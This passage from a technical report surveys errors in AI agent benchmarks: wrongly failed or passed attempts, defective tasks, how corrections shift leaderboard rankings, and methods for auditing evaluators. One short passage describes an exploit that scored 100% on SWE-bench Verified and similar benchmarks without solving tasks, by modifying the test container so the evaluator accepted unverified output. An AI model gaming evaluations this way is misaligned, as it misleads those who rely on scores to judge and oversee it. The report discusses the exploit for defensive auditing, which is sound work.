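An auditor that reads failed attempts might wrongly attribute the failures to defects in the task. To check this, Wang and colleagues looked at how often agents had passed the flagged tasks. On most benchmarks, the agent had passed a fair number of the tasks with major defects, so the auditor wasn't simply listing failures. It could still be more likely to flag difficult tasks, and some of the rise in scores may come from that.

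### Failed attempts by computer-use agents

ABA's static audit shows which tasks look defective, but not how often a defect changed a verdict. Dong and colleagues started from the verdicts. They drew 150 recorded failures from public collections of attempts on five benchmarks, balancing the sample across agents and applications. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet each read every attempt, screenshots included, and chose one of four explanations:

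- The agent failed.
- The agent succeeded, but the evaluator rejected its work.
- The task was broken, so no agent could have completed it.
- The record didn't settle the question.

Without seeing the models' answers, two groups of people then judged 104 of the attempts, including all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or its cause. For the other 46, the team used the models' shared answer.

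By this count, 23 of the 150 fail verdicts (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%:

| Benchmark | Failures checked | Good work rejected | Broken task | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (self-hosted websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
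| AssistantBench (the live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

The agents didn't complete the seven broken tasks, so the failure verdicts on those tasks are arguably not wrong. Only the other 16 verdicts are false failures, which is 10.7% of the sample.

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same rate for unrelated reasons. WebArena's evaluator sometimes rejects correct answers. In one attempt, the agent correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among the top ten posts on a forum, but the evaluator marked it as failed. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where one agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google. A better answer check would fix WebArena's problem but not AssistantBench's.

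OSWorld had both kinds of fault. Its scripts check the final state of a virtual computer and sometimes reject a valid alternative solution. One task involves the battery level of a virtual computer that has no battery. WorkArena checks specific fields in business records, and the auditors found no runs wrongly marked as failures there. This doesn't show whether its passes were correct, and Xiao and Cai found a loose time limit in its successor, WorkArena++.

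The samples for individual benchmarks are small. Finding no errors in 24 failures is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%. WebArena's five errors in 23 failures are compatible with a rate anywhere from 10% to 42%.

The judges also disagreed with one another. On the 104 attempts that all four judged, Claude Sonnet called 7.7% of the fail verdicts wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group each called 13.5% wrong, and the other human group called 20.2% wrong. The 95% interval accounts for chance in which failures the team sampled, but not for the choice of judge. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 detected 8 false failures instead of 14, and Claude detected 6 instead of 10.

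Annotators for *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) checked every attempt that the OSWorld-Verified scripts had passed and found no false passes. They did find false failures. In one, an agent had added a spreadsheet column at position D, but the script checked only column C. The absence of false passes may not carry over to web tasks, since the expert recheck of AgentRewardBench found some. In *VeriCUA* (2026), an automatic checker contradicted the stored pass or fail verdict on 81 of 814 attempts (10%) from AndroidWorld, OSWorld and WebArena, but some of those contradictions will be the checker's mistakes.

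### Tool-calling benchmarks

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts review both passes and failures. The experts spent 89 hours on 496 attempts from four benchmarks in which agents call tools, and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them:

| Benchmark | Evaluator | Attempts | Disagreements | False failures | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
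| τ²-bench retail | Database comparison and text checks | 112 | 11 (9.8%) | 8 | 3 |
| MCP-Atlas | Model judge | 89 | 12 (13.5%) | Not reported | Not reported |
| BFCL v4 | Comparison of function calls and simulator state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) | Not reported | Not reported |
| LiveMCPBench | Model judge | 95 | 29 (30.5%) | Not reported | Not reported |
| All | | 496 | 92 (18.5%) | | |

The missing split between wrong passes and wrong failures is a serious gap, because the two kinds of error cancel out in a score. On τ²-bench, correcting the 11 verdicts would add eight passes and remove three, raising the score by 4.5 points. On LiveMCPBench, correcting 29 verdicts could change the score by anywhere from almost nothing to 30 points, depending on the split.

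BFCL's evaluator compares a simulator's final state with a stored one. In a subset of 50 tasks, 20 of the 25 recorded failures were state mismatches. In some of these, the agent had left out a required action, but in others it failed because of differences in punctuation or in details unrelated to the request.

In one of the paper's two τ²-bench examples, a false failure, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent answers $708 ($402 + $306), but the evaluator searches for "1628", a total that includes the cancelled flights. This looks like a plain label error. The paper also lists the example under retail, although a task about flight reservations must belong to the airline domain.

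In the false pass, a customer wants to return two orders, and the agent transfers the customer to a human without returning anything. The attempt passes because the database is supposed to stay unchanged. If the task's author expected no return, the transfer may have been an acceptable ending, in which case the pass would be correct.

Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent on the same 95 tasks. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. For each task, a model lists key points that the attempt should cover, and a model then judges the attempt against that list. Both steps are repeated in every run, so the same work can be judged against a stricter list the second time.

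That is a lot of variation. If each task independently had a 69.4% chance of passing, the standard deviation would be √(0.694 × 0.306 / 95), or 4.7 points. The real figure should be lower, since an agent reliably passes some tasks and reliably fails others. Either most of the verdicts were largely due to chance, or something affected many tasks in the same run. The agent also redid every task in each run, so the experiment can't show how much of the variation came from the judge. Measuring that would require judging one fixed set of attempts repeatedly.

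Vaghasiya and colleagues also have a conflict of interest, because they offer a competing benchmark, Tool-Veritas. They report that its verdicts match expert judgments 95.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the four benchmarks they audited. The tasks and most of the agents were different, and the team acknowledges that this isn't a controlled comparison. The paper doesn't mention hiding the official verdicts from the experts. The 18.5% figure could still be right, but a group without a competing benchmark should repeat the audit.

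### Why the percentages can't be averaged

| Source | Estimate | Unit | Sampling frame | Auditor | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 25.7% (agents 20.6%, coding 14.1%) | Task | 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.7, with people checking a small sample | A major defect, which expertise can't overcome |
| Buchanan and colleagues | 31% | Task | All 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 | AI agents and maintainers, using community reports | A defect that the maintainers agreed to repair |
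| Dong and colleagues | 15.3% | Fail verdict | 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks | Two models and two human groups | Good work rejected, or a broken task |
| Vaghasiya and colleagues | 18.5% | Pass or fail verdict | 496 attempts from four benchmarks | Three experts | Any disagreement with the experts |
| *VeriCUA* | 10% | Pass or fail verdict | 814 attempts from three benchmarks | An automatic checker | Any contradiction, confirmed or not |

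Averaging these percentages would not give a meaningful error rate, because they are shares of different things. For example, ABA found major defects in 16.3% of OSWorld-Verified's tasks, and Dong and colleagues found that 17.5% of OSWorld's fail verdicts were wrong. These similar figures don't confirm each other, because the first is a share of tasks and the second is a share of fail verdicts.

As on SWE-bench Verified, faulty tasks make up a larger share of failures for stronger agents, so the share of failure verdicts that are wrong may be higher than 15.3% for agents stronger than those in the sample.

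Even ABA's 25.7% is an average over unevenly sampled benchmarks, and a different cap on tasks per benchmark would have changed it. The natural_reasoning benchmark contributed 200 of its more than one million tasks, while PatientSim contributed all three of its tasks.

### Correcting for the auditor's mistakes

An audit's flag rate is too high if some of the flags are wrong and too low if the auditor misses defects. Two numbers describe these mistakes. Precision, P, is the share of flagged tasks that really are defective. Recall, R, is the share of defective tasks that the auditor flags. If F is the share of tasks flagged and D is the share that are defective, then F × P and D × R both give the share of tasks that are defective and flagged. Therefore

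D = F × P / R

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Buchanan and colleagues report a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4% for their automated audit, measured against the 28 tasks that the maintainers repaired. Those figures correspond to 35 flagged tasks, 20 of which were among the 28. The formula gives 35 × 0.571 / 0.714 = 28, as it has to when all three inputs come from the same tasks. (The audit had also helped to choose the repairs, so its precision and recall probably look better than they should.)

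ABA flagged 25.7% of tasks, and reviewers fully agreed with 73% of the major findings they checked. Multiplying the two gives 18.8% of tasks with a confirmed major defect. Dividing by the recall on the two scientific benchmarks gives

- 18.8% / 0.833 = 22.5%
- 18.8% / 0.625 = 30.0%

So roughly 23 to 30% of the tasks would be defective. This is only an illustration, because the inputs come from different models and benchmarks. The flag rate comes from Claude Opus 4.7 on 168 benchmarks, the precision from 12 of the best-known ones, and the recall from Claude Opus 4.6 on 36 known defects in two scientific benchmarks. If we instead used the recall of 35 to 60% from *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?*, the estimate would be 31 to 54%.

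Also, the 73% is a share of findings, not of tasks. The 8,819 tasks flagged with a major defect had 14,024 major findings between them. If a task has two findings and each is independently right 73% of the time, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.27² = 93%. The share of flagged tasks that are defective could therefore be well above 73%.

Borrowed inputs can make the estimate badly wrong, as they do for SWE-bench Verified. ABA's static audit rated 21 of the benchmark's tasks as having major defects, and the same correction turns that into 18 to 25 defective tasks. OpenAI's engineers found 82. If they were right, the auditor's recall for major defects on this benchmark was at most 21/82, or 26%, far below the 62.5% to 83.3% used in the calculation. Part of the gap comes from OpenAI's lower threshold for a defect, which the formula cannot account for.

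## How much do the errors change scores and rankings?

Simple algebra shows that wrong verdicts do little harm to a ranking if they affect every agent equally, but that even a small difference in how often they affect each agent can put the wrong agent on top.

### A model of wrong verdicts

Let s be an agent's true success rate, the share of its attempts that really did the task. Let a be the false-failure rate, the share of those good attempts that the evaluator fails, and b the false-pass rate, the share of bad attempts that it passes. The recorded score is then

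p = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b

The first term counts the good attempts that pass and the second counts the bad ones that pass. Rearranging gives p = b + s(1 − a − b). If two agents have the same a and b, the lone b cancels when we subtract one score from the other:

p₁ − p₂ = (1 − a − b)(s₁ − s₂)

The factor 1 − a − b is positive as long as good work passes more often than bad work. If the error rates are the same for two agents, the errors therefore shrink the gap between their scores but don't change their order.

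Suppose agent A truly succeeds 80% of the time and agent B 75%, with a = 0.15 and b = 0.05 for both:

- A scores 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.69
- B scores 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.65

The errors shrink the gap from 5 points to 4, which makes it harder to tell from chance. If the two agents' results were independent, a study would need about twice as many tasks to detect the smaller gap with the same confidence. With Datacurve's estimates for SWE-Bench Pro (a = 0.24 and b = 0.085), a true gap of 10 points would shrink to less than 7.

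Now suppose that only A's false-failure rate changes:

| A's false-failure rate | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 69% | 65% |
| 0.20 | 65% | 65% |
| 0.22 | 63.4% | 65% |

The agents tie when A's a reaches 0.20, and B, the worse agent, leads when it reaches 0.22. Each extra percentage point of a lowers A's score by 0.8 points, because 80% of A's attempts are good and only good attempts can be wrongly failed. False passes affect strong agents less, because strong agents make fewer bad attempts. B would tie with A through false passes alone if its b rose from 0.05 to 0.21.

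### Why error rates differ between agents

An evaluator that accepts only one form of a correct answer lowers the scores of agents that use another. In the refund task, an agent that usually writes "$46" has a higher *a* than one that writes "46.00". A capable agent may also be marked wrong for a valid solution that the task's author never considered, while a conventional agent does what the reference solution does. An agent that learned the reference solution in training has a lower *a* on tasks with unstated requirements, such as pylint-4551.

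Environment defects can be just as selective. Buchanan and colleagues describe an earlier repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in which the company Z.ai added a small system utility whose absence had crashed the agent program Claude Code. Z.ai's environment fixes raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

Two agents with identical habits can also have different error rates if they solve different tasks. For example, a benchmark might have 80 sound tasks and 20 hard ones whose evaluators reject every solution. A strong agent correctly solves 70 of the sound tasks and 15 of the broken ones, and a weak agent solves 65 and 3. Their true success rates are 85% and 68%, but they score 70% and 65%. The evaluators reject 15 of the strong agent's 85 correct solutions (a = 0.18) and only 3 of the weak agent's 68 (a = 0.04). Something similar happened on Terminal-Bench, where 19 of the 28 repaired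 tasks were hard and the two weakest agents gained nothing from the repairs.

### Sixteen text-to-SQL systems before and after

The largest published change in rankings comes from text-to-SQL benchmarks, where a system turns a question into a database query written in SQL. Each item has a question, a reference query, and sometimes a note with background knowledge. A system passes an item if its query returns the same result as the reference query.

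Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) audited two text-to-SQL benchmarks in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. An AI agent ran test queries against each database and reported suspected errors, two of the researchers independently checked every report, and the team then looked for similar errors in other items. They found errors in 263 of 498 items (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev and in 76 of 121 (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow. The most common kind, found in about 58% of the faulty items, was a reference query based on a misunderstanding of the data or of how the tables fit together. Between a quarter and a third of the faulty items had an ambiguous question, so these error rates include underdetermined items as well as label errors.

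To measure the effect on rankings, the team drew 100 random items from BIRD's development set of 1,534 and corrected 48 of them. They changed the reference query in 41, the question in 19 and the background note in 17, and some items needed several changes. In six they also changed the database, because a wrong query could return the right answer on the existing data. One of these six questions asks who had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The lap times are stored as text, so a query that sorts them alphabetically puts 11 minutes before 2 minutes, but no lap in the data was long enough for this to matter. The team added a fictional driver with a lap of just over 11 minutes, rewrote the question to say which races it covered, and corrected the reference query.

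They then ran 16 open-source systems on the original and corrected items. Scores rose for 12 systems and fell for four:

| System | Rank | Relative change in score |
|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 7th to joint 1st | +30.6% (62% to 81%) |
| GenaSQL | 6th to joint 1st | +26.6% (64% to 81%) |
| MAC-SQL | 14th to 5th | +29.3% |
| GSR | 4th to 13th | +3% |
| Contextual-SQL | 1st to 7th | Fell by less than 7% |
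| OpenSearch-SQL | 2nd to 11th | Fell by less than 7% |
| DTS-SQL | Down six places | Fell by less than 7% |
| SFT CodeS-15B | Down one place | −7.1% (56% to 52%) |

Over all 16 systems, the average move was five places.

The individual verdicts show how grading error rates can differ between systems. On 12 items where the team had corrected only the reference query, CHESS went from fail to pass. In 11 of these, its original query already matched the corrected answer, so the failures had been false. In five of the 12, the annotators had forgotten the keyword DISTINCT, which stops a count from including the same thing twice. SFT CodeS-15B made the same mistake on two of those five items, so it had been wrongly passed on questions that CHESS was wrongly failed on. It may have learned the annotators' habits from fine-tuning on similar data.

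Not all of the change comes from corrected verdicts, because the systems were run again and some of the questions had changed. Fourteen of CHESS's 26 new passes were on items with a rewritten question or note. CHESS also lost seven passes, only four of them on corrected items. The other three losses probably occurred because CHESS wrote a different query on the new run, or because of a correction to a table description that several items share.

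Small differences in score can also produce large changes in rank. CHESS and MAC-SQL started seven places apart, but CHESS had 62 correct answers and MAC-SQL's percentage gain implies that it had 58. Jin and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the gaps between systems. They report Spearman correlations between rankings, which are 1 when two orders are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. The ranking on the 100 original items correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, but at only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected items.

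That comparison is a useful control because the first correlation would also be low if 100 items were too few to rank these systems at all. With 16 systems, the rough 95% intervals for the two correlations are 0.61 to 0.95 and −0.21 to 0.70, so the drop is probably real but its size is very uncertain. CHESS's lead over SFT CodeS-15B grew from 6 points to 29, and the standard error of the later gap is only about 6 points, so scores on the original items clearly understated a large difference between those two systems.

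How the items are repaired also affects the ranking. Correcting only the reference queries and leaving ambiguous questions unchanged produced a ranking that correlated at just 0.59 with the ranking on the fully corrected items. Leaving out the database changes made almost no difference (a correlation of 0.95). Part of the new order depends on how the auditors chose to word the questions, so there is no single corrected leaderboard.

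### Extra tests for SWE-bench

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the source of the seaborn example with missing data, looks for false passes. The researchers had GPT-4o write additional tests for SWE-bench tasks, then ran them on the gold patch and on every agent's patch that had passed the original tests. When an agent's patch behaved differently from the gold patch, two of the researchers read the patches and decided whether the original tests had been too weak.

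On SWE-bench Verified, they found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks. Of the 584 patches that had passed those tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. They also repaired the program that reads test results from the log. It could record a line of description as a test's name when the name and result were on separate lines. The repair changed the recorded tests for 271 tasks and exposed 79 wrong patches. With both fixes, 169 patches no longer passed.

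Eleven of the 45 agents on the leaderboard (24.4%) changed rank. In the talk *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu describes this as 24% rank changes in the top 50. The before-and-after scores show only minor reordering. The 169 patches average fewer than four per agent, and no agent's score fell by more than 1.6 points. Only two of the 990 possible pairs of agents swapped order. One pair had been two tasks apart and the other one task apart. All the other rank changes came from ties forming or breaking.

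At the top of the ranking, for example, Amazon Q Developer Agent fell from 55.0% and devlo from 54.2% to a tie at 53.6%. Amazon's agent lost seven passes because of wrong patches, and devlo lost three. If each of those ten patches had been equally likely to belong to either agent, a split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 easier tasks, 18 of 44 ranks changed. Eight pairs of agents swapped places, and no pair had been more than four tasks apart.

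UTBoost rechecks only patches that passed, so scores can only go down. In the model's terms, it lowers b and leaves a unchanged. The overly strict tests that OpenAI later found in the same benchmark still reject correct work. The extra tests could even raise a, because they treat the gold patch's behaviour as correct and may therefore enforce a choice that the issue never mentioned. Manual review is the only safeguard against this.

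### A tie between two data agents

*ELT-Bench* (2025) tests whether agents can build data pipelines, which extract data from various sources, load it into a warehouse and transform it into finished tables. It covers 100 pipelines and 203 finished tables. An agent passes a table only if every column matches the stored version.

Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026), in *ELT-Bench-Verified*, ran SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that it loaded the data correctly for 96 pipelines but got only 46 of the 203 tables right (22.7%). They audited the 660 columns that didn't match. Claude Opus 4.5 tried to work out which query would reproduce each stored column, and a data engineer read all the reports. The benchmark was at fault for 218 columns (33%):

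- In 156, the agent's answer was equivalent to the stored one but in another form. For example, the agent gave Aruba's growth rate as 0.0441 and the stored value was 4.41.
- In 32, the description was ambiguous, such as "the 2010 season" for football leagues whose seasons span two years.
- In 30, no reasonable query produced the stored values. One column was supposed to mark posts by the "most influential user", but it marked two users who ranked about 306th by reputation.

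The team rewrote the comparison script to accept equivalent forms. They kept the ambiguous columns because they thought agents should be able to cope with ambiguity. To correct the 30 wrong columns, they had three engineers write queries independently, but pairs of engineers agreed only 58% of the time on average, so the team removed those columns instead.

| Correction | Tables passed by SWE-Agent |
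|---|---|
| None | 46 of 203 (22.7%) |
| New comparison script only | 61 (30.0%) |
| Wrong columns removed only | 50 (24.6%) |
| Both | 66 (32.5%) |

The old and new scripts scored the same single run of each agent, so run-to-run chance can't explain the rise. Three engineers who didn't know either script's results checked 20 of the newly accepted columns and judged all 20 correct, which suggests the new script wasn't too lenient.

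After the corrections, a simpler agent that used the same model passed 66 tables, up from 41. This turned SWE-Agent's lead of five tables into a tie, though the two agents didn't pass the same 66 tables. The audit had looked only at SWE-Agent's failures, so the other agent's larger gain is good evidence that the corrections weren't tailored to SWE-Agent. The scores don't establish which agent is better, before or after the corrections, because a lead of five tables out of 203 has a standard error of about eight if the results are independent.

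### What happens when tasks are dropped

Zanoli and colleagues removed 30 columns, and some audits remove whole tasks. Removing tasks raises an agent's score whenever its pass rate on them is lower than on the rest, whether or not those tasks are defective. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, and an auditor drops 20 tasks, of which the agent passed five. The score rises from 60% to 55/80, or 69%. The average rise of 10.5 points that Wang and colleagues found after dropping flagged tasks therefore doesn't measure how much the defects had lowered the agents' scores.

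Dropping tasks that every agent fails can't change the ranking. If two agents pass 400 and 395 of 500 tasks, dropping 50 that both fail raises their scores from 80% and 79% to 88.9% and 87.8%. The ranking can change only when the dropped tasks include some that certain agents passed and others failed, and an auditor's mistakes do the most damage on those tasks.

Dropping tasks can also reorder agents by changing the mix of tasks. If most of the flagged tasks involve databases, the agent that is best with databases will fall in the rankings, even if all its passes were legitimate. Repairing the tasks instead avoids much of this problem.

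### Paired comparisons

All the agents on a leaderboard usually attempt the same tasks, so two agents can be compared task by task. Tasks that both pass or both fail don't affect the gap between them. Suppose A passes 32 tasks that B fails, and B passes 28 that A fails, out of 500. A leads by four tasks, or 0.8 percentage points. The standard error of that lead is roughly the square root of the number of tasks on which they differ, divided by the total number of tasks, which is √60/500, or 1.5 points. The 95% interval runs from −2.2 to 3.8 points, so A's lead could easily be due to chance.

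Suppose that after the auditors correct the ground truth, A passes 26 tasks that B fails, and B passes 40 that A fails. B overtakes A and now leads by 2.8 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 6.0. Neither the original ranking nor the corrected one is reliable.

We can still test whether the correction favoured B. Suppose the new verdicts moved the gap towards B on 24 tasks and towards A on six. The net shift is 18 tasks, or 3.6 points, with an interval from 1.5 to 5.7. The old ground truth therefore put B at a disadvantage relative to A, even though we can't say which agent is better. Readers can't separate these two claims if a paper reports only the two rankings.

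With many agents, researchers usually compute the intervals with a bootstrap. They draw tasks at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original set, recalculate every score and gap, and repeat this a few thousand times. They must score every agent on the same draw to keep the comparison paired. *fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, reports intervals only for differences between pairs of models, because separate intervals for each model don't account for the same tasks tending to be hard for different models.

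*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) applies this kind of bootstrap to changes in model rankings on cybersecurity questions after the benchmarks' scoring was standardised. Each of the 35 moves of at least three places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of 5,000 draws, but adjacent models often had overlapping intervals.

### Removing random tasks as a control

When an audit drops tasks, a useful control is to drop the same number at random and see how often the ranking changes. For the two agents that were four tasks apart on 500, dropping 100 tasks at random will put B, the lower-scoring agent, ahead about 12% of the time and produce a tie about 7% of the time. One reversed pair after an audit is therefore weak evidence that the audit found real errors.

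For a whole leaderboard, the researcher counts how many pairs of agents change order when the flagged tasks go, then counts again for, say, 1,000 random sets of the same size. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random sets with at least as many reversals) / (1 + number of random sets)

The random sets should contain the same mix of task types as the flagged set, or a change in the mix will look like an effect of the defects. They should also be about as difficult, because dropping hard tasks and dropping easy tasks affect a ranking differently. If nearly all of a benchmark's flagged tasks are ones that every agent fails, there may be too few sound tasks of the same difficulty to match them.

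Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, ran this kind of control on five question-answering benchmarks. They kept the half of the questions that least favoured any one family of models, such as Llama or Qwen, and looked at pairs of models from different families that scored within one point of each other. They compared the result with those from 1,000 random halves with the same mix of subjects and difficulty.

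| Benchmark | Close pairs reversed by the chosen half | Close pairs reversed by a typical random half |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

A third of WinoGrande's close pairs reversed, but the control shows that random selection reverses about as many. On the other four benchmarks, the choice of questions mattered well beyond chance. Zheng and Yang weren't looking for wrong answers, so the result supports the method but isn't evidence about label errors.

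Neither kind of test protects against someone choosing what to drop after seeing the results. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) examines leaderboards that rank chatbots by people's votes between pairs of answers. Removing a very small, deliberately chosen share of the votes often changed which models came first, even when the ranking allowed for bootstrap intervals. An auditor should finalize the list of faulty tasks before recalculating any score.

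### Which results hold up

Repairing nearly a third of Terminal-Bench's tasks changed agents' scores but preserved their broad order. Buchanan and colleagues repaired the 28 faulty tasks instead of dropping them, and ran 19 agents on both versions. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.958, with a bootstrap interval over tasks of 0.881 to 0.979. Individual scores changed by up to 12 points, but no agent moved more than three places.

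The repairs raised some pass rates and lowered others, whereas an audit of failures alone could only have raised them. Five tasks rose from pass rates of at most 15% to more than 50%, accounting for about 63% of all the change on the repaired tasks. On another task, which involved fixing a document's layout, the pass rate fell from 53% to 37% because the old evaluator had passed wrong outputs after a broken environment left it with nothing to check against.

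If all the agents had equal error rates and nothing else had changed, their new scores would lie close to a straight line when plotted against the old ones. Most of the 19 agents are fairly near the fitted line, but Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 is more than 7 points above it and rose three places, while Codex with GPT-5.4 is below it. This suggests the old defects hurt some agents more than others. But the published interval covers only the overall correlation, so it doesn't establish that any particular agent's new rank is correct.

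| Study | How the new scores were produced | Test of the ranking | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and colleagues | Tasks repaired, agents run again | Bootstrap interval for the rank correlation | A stable broad order; no firm conclusion about single moves |
| Jin and colleagues | Items repaired, systems run again | Comparison with the full set, but no intervals for gaps | Probably real reordering overall; exact places uncertain |
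| Yu and colleagues | Same patches, stricter tests | None | Slightly lower scores; almost no reordering |
| Zanoli and colleagues | Same outputs, new script and fewer columns | None | Higher scores for both agents; no conclusion about which is better |

Wang and colleagues re-ranked coding agents after dropping tasks, but the agents' scores were close together, so dropping the same number of tasks at random might also have changed the order. The re-rankings would need to be compared with such random removals before anyone read much into them. This check doesn't apply to the airline tasks, where GPT-5's lead grew, or to the rescored tax answers, because the order didn't change in either case.

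Outside agent benchmarks, *RankShift* (2026) compares 16 systems that convert documents to structured text. Switching between two combinations of ground-truth format and matching rule reversed the order of 35.8% of system pairs (95% interval 30.0% to 39.2%) and replaced three of the top five systems. Neither version included any error corrections. A large change in rankings can therefore be statistically reliable without showing which ranking to believe.

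## How should a multi-step agent task be audited?

The wrong verdicts have to be found before a ranking can be corrected, and no single check will reveal them all. Reading the refund task can reveal a missing rule but not a tool that writes to the database too late. Running the reference solution can reveal the late tool, but not a typing error that is in both the solution and the evaluator. It makes sense to start with the quickest checks, so that experts don't spend hours judging attempts that a broken tool has spoiled.

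### Read the policy before the answer

The auditor works out the acceptable outcomes from the instruction and the policy before opening the reference solution. For the refund task, that means reading the customer's request, the order record and the shop's rules, then listing every outcome that a competent employee could defend. If the policy covers delivery charges, the list has one entry, $46. If it doesn't, the list has two, $40 and $46, and the task is underdetermined. An auditor who has already written $46 will quickly notice that a stored answer of $64 looks wrong, whereas one who saw the $64 first might look for a way to justify it.

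The list should include duties that the customer never mentions. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that writes evaluators for agent tasks, points out that company policy may require the agent to get confirmation before issuing a refund and to report back afterwards.

Some omissions from an instruction are harmless. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the current version of the BenchGuard paper, separates details that an agent can discover while working from choices that it can't. The agent can find the $6 delivery charge in the order record, but no record shows whether the shop refunds delivery, so the instruction needs to state the refund policy but not the charge.

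Next, the auditor notes which clause decides each task and compares the tasks decided by the same clause. This comparison would show that the kettle and the teapot have opposite outcomes under the same damaged-goods rule.

The auditor should also check the tools, for example by calling the refund tool once and seeing whether the change in the refund table matches the tool's description. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that finding a faulty tool isn't enough to show which scores are affected, because someone still has to trace which fields the evaluator reads. If the tool stores the wrong date but the evaluator compares only amounts, the error doesn't change the verdicts.

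### Run attempts with a known correct verdict

An evaluator's code can look right and still misjudge an attempt. The auditor therefore builds a set of attempts, decides in advance which ones deserve a pass, and runs them all. This set tests the refund script, which compares the refund table with the expected one and searches the messages for "46.00":

| Attempt | What it does | Correct verdict | Script's verdict |
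|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Refunds $46.00 and writes "46.00" | Pass | Pass |
| Empty attempt | Ends the conversation at once | Fail | Fail |
| Damaged, wrong amount | Refunds $45.00 and writes "46.00" | Fail | Fail |
| Damaged, missing step | Refunds $46.00 but sends no message | Fail | Fail |
| Damaged, false promise | Refunds $46.00 and promises "$146.00" | Fail | **Pass** |
| Correct, extra step | Looks up the order twice, then does the same as the reference solution | Pass | Pass |
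| Correct, other wording | Refunds $46.00 and writes "$46" | Pass | **Fail** |

The script grades two of the seven attempts incorrectly, passing one that should fail and failing one that should pass. Each damaged attempt differs from the reference solution in only one way, so the auditor can tell which check is wrong.

Attempts derived from the reference solution repeat its mistakes, such as a $64.00 that also appears in the evaluator. The set therefore needs at least one attempt written from the instruction and policy alone. The auditor already has one, the $46 from the first step. A script that checks for $64.00 will mark it wrong.

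An attempt that cheats is also worth including. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. The tests ran in a container that the agent or its patch could modify, and the evaluator accepted the test output without verifying it. In the refund task, the auditor could try writing $46.00 straight into the refund table without issuing a refund.

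### What Veritas's gates exposed

Zhang and colleagues wanted to compare AI-written evaluators with the official ones, so they first had to establish which official verdicts they could trust. They accepted a task only if it passed a series of checks, which they call gates:

1. The evaluator passes the reference solution.
2. It passes some attempts and fails others, which rules out an evaluator that always gives the same verdict.
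3. If the team deletes one of the evaluator's checks, at least one attempt exposes the deletion.
4. A person examines every unexpected verdict and decides whether the attempt or the evaluator is at fault.
5. Three repeated runs give the same verdicts.

The third gate tests the attempts more than the evaluator. If the auditor deletes the search for "46.00" from the refund script, the attempt that sends no message passes, which reveals the deletion. A set of attempts with only wrong amounts would get the same verdicts with or without the search, so it would not test the search.

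The team ran all five gates on τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified, and the first, second and fourth on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and its science edition. They audited three further benchmarks with similar made-up attempts. These are the defects that they confirmed by running an attempt through the real evaluator:

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 evaluators pass a wrong attempt or fail a correct one |
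| τ²-bench, airline and banking | 146 | 33 fail the empty attempt but pass a slightly damaged one; 23 give the empty attempt full marks |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 give full marks to the reference solution with one block of changes removed |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 change their verdict on identical input; 47 fail a correct paraphrase |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 pass a defective output |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 39 | 3 pass a defective output |

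Agents' Last Exam is a benchmark with a separate evaluator program for each task. An AI agent read about 43,000 lines of evaluator code and reported 723 suspected defects. A second AI agent tried to refute each one, with any doubt counting as a refutation, and 158 remained. The auditors could test 70 of these. They confirmed 36 and refuted two. One test didn't run, and 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't score full marks in the auditors' environment.

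The 36 confirmed defects affect 27 tasks, a third of those audited. Including the untested survivors would raise the number of affected tasks to 62. Only two of the 38 conclusive tests contradicted the auditor, so the true number is probably well above 27, though the defects that the team could turn into a concrete test may have been the clearest ones.

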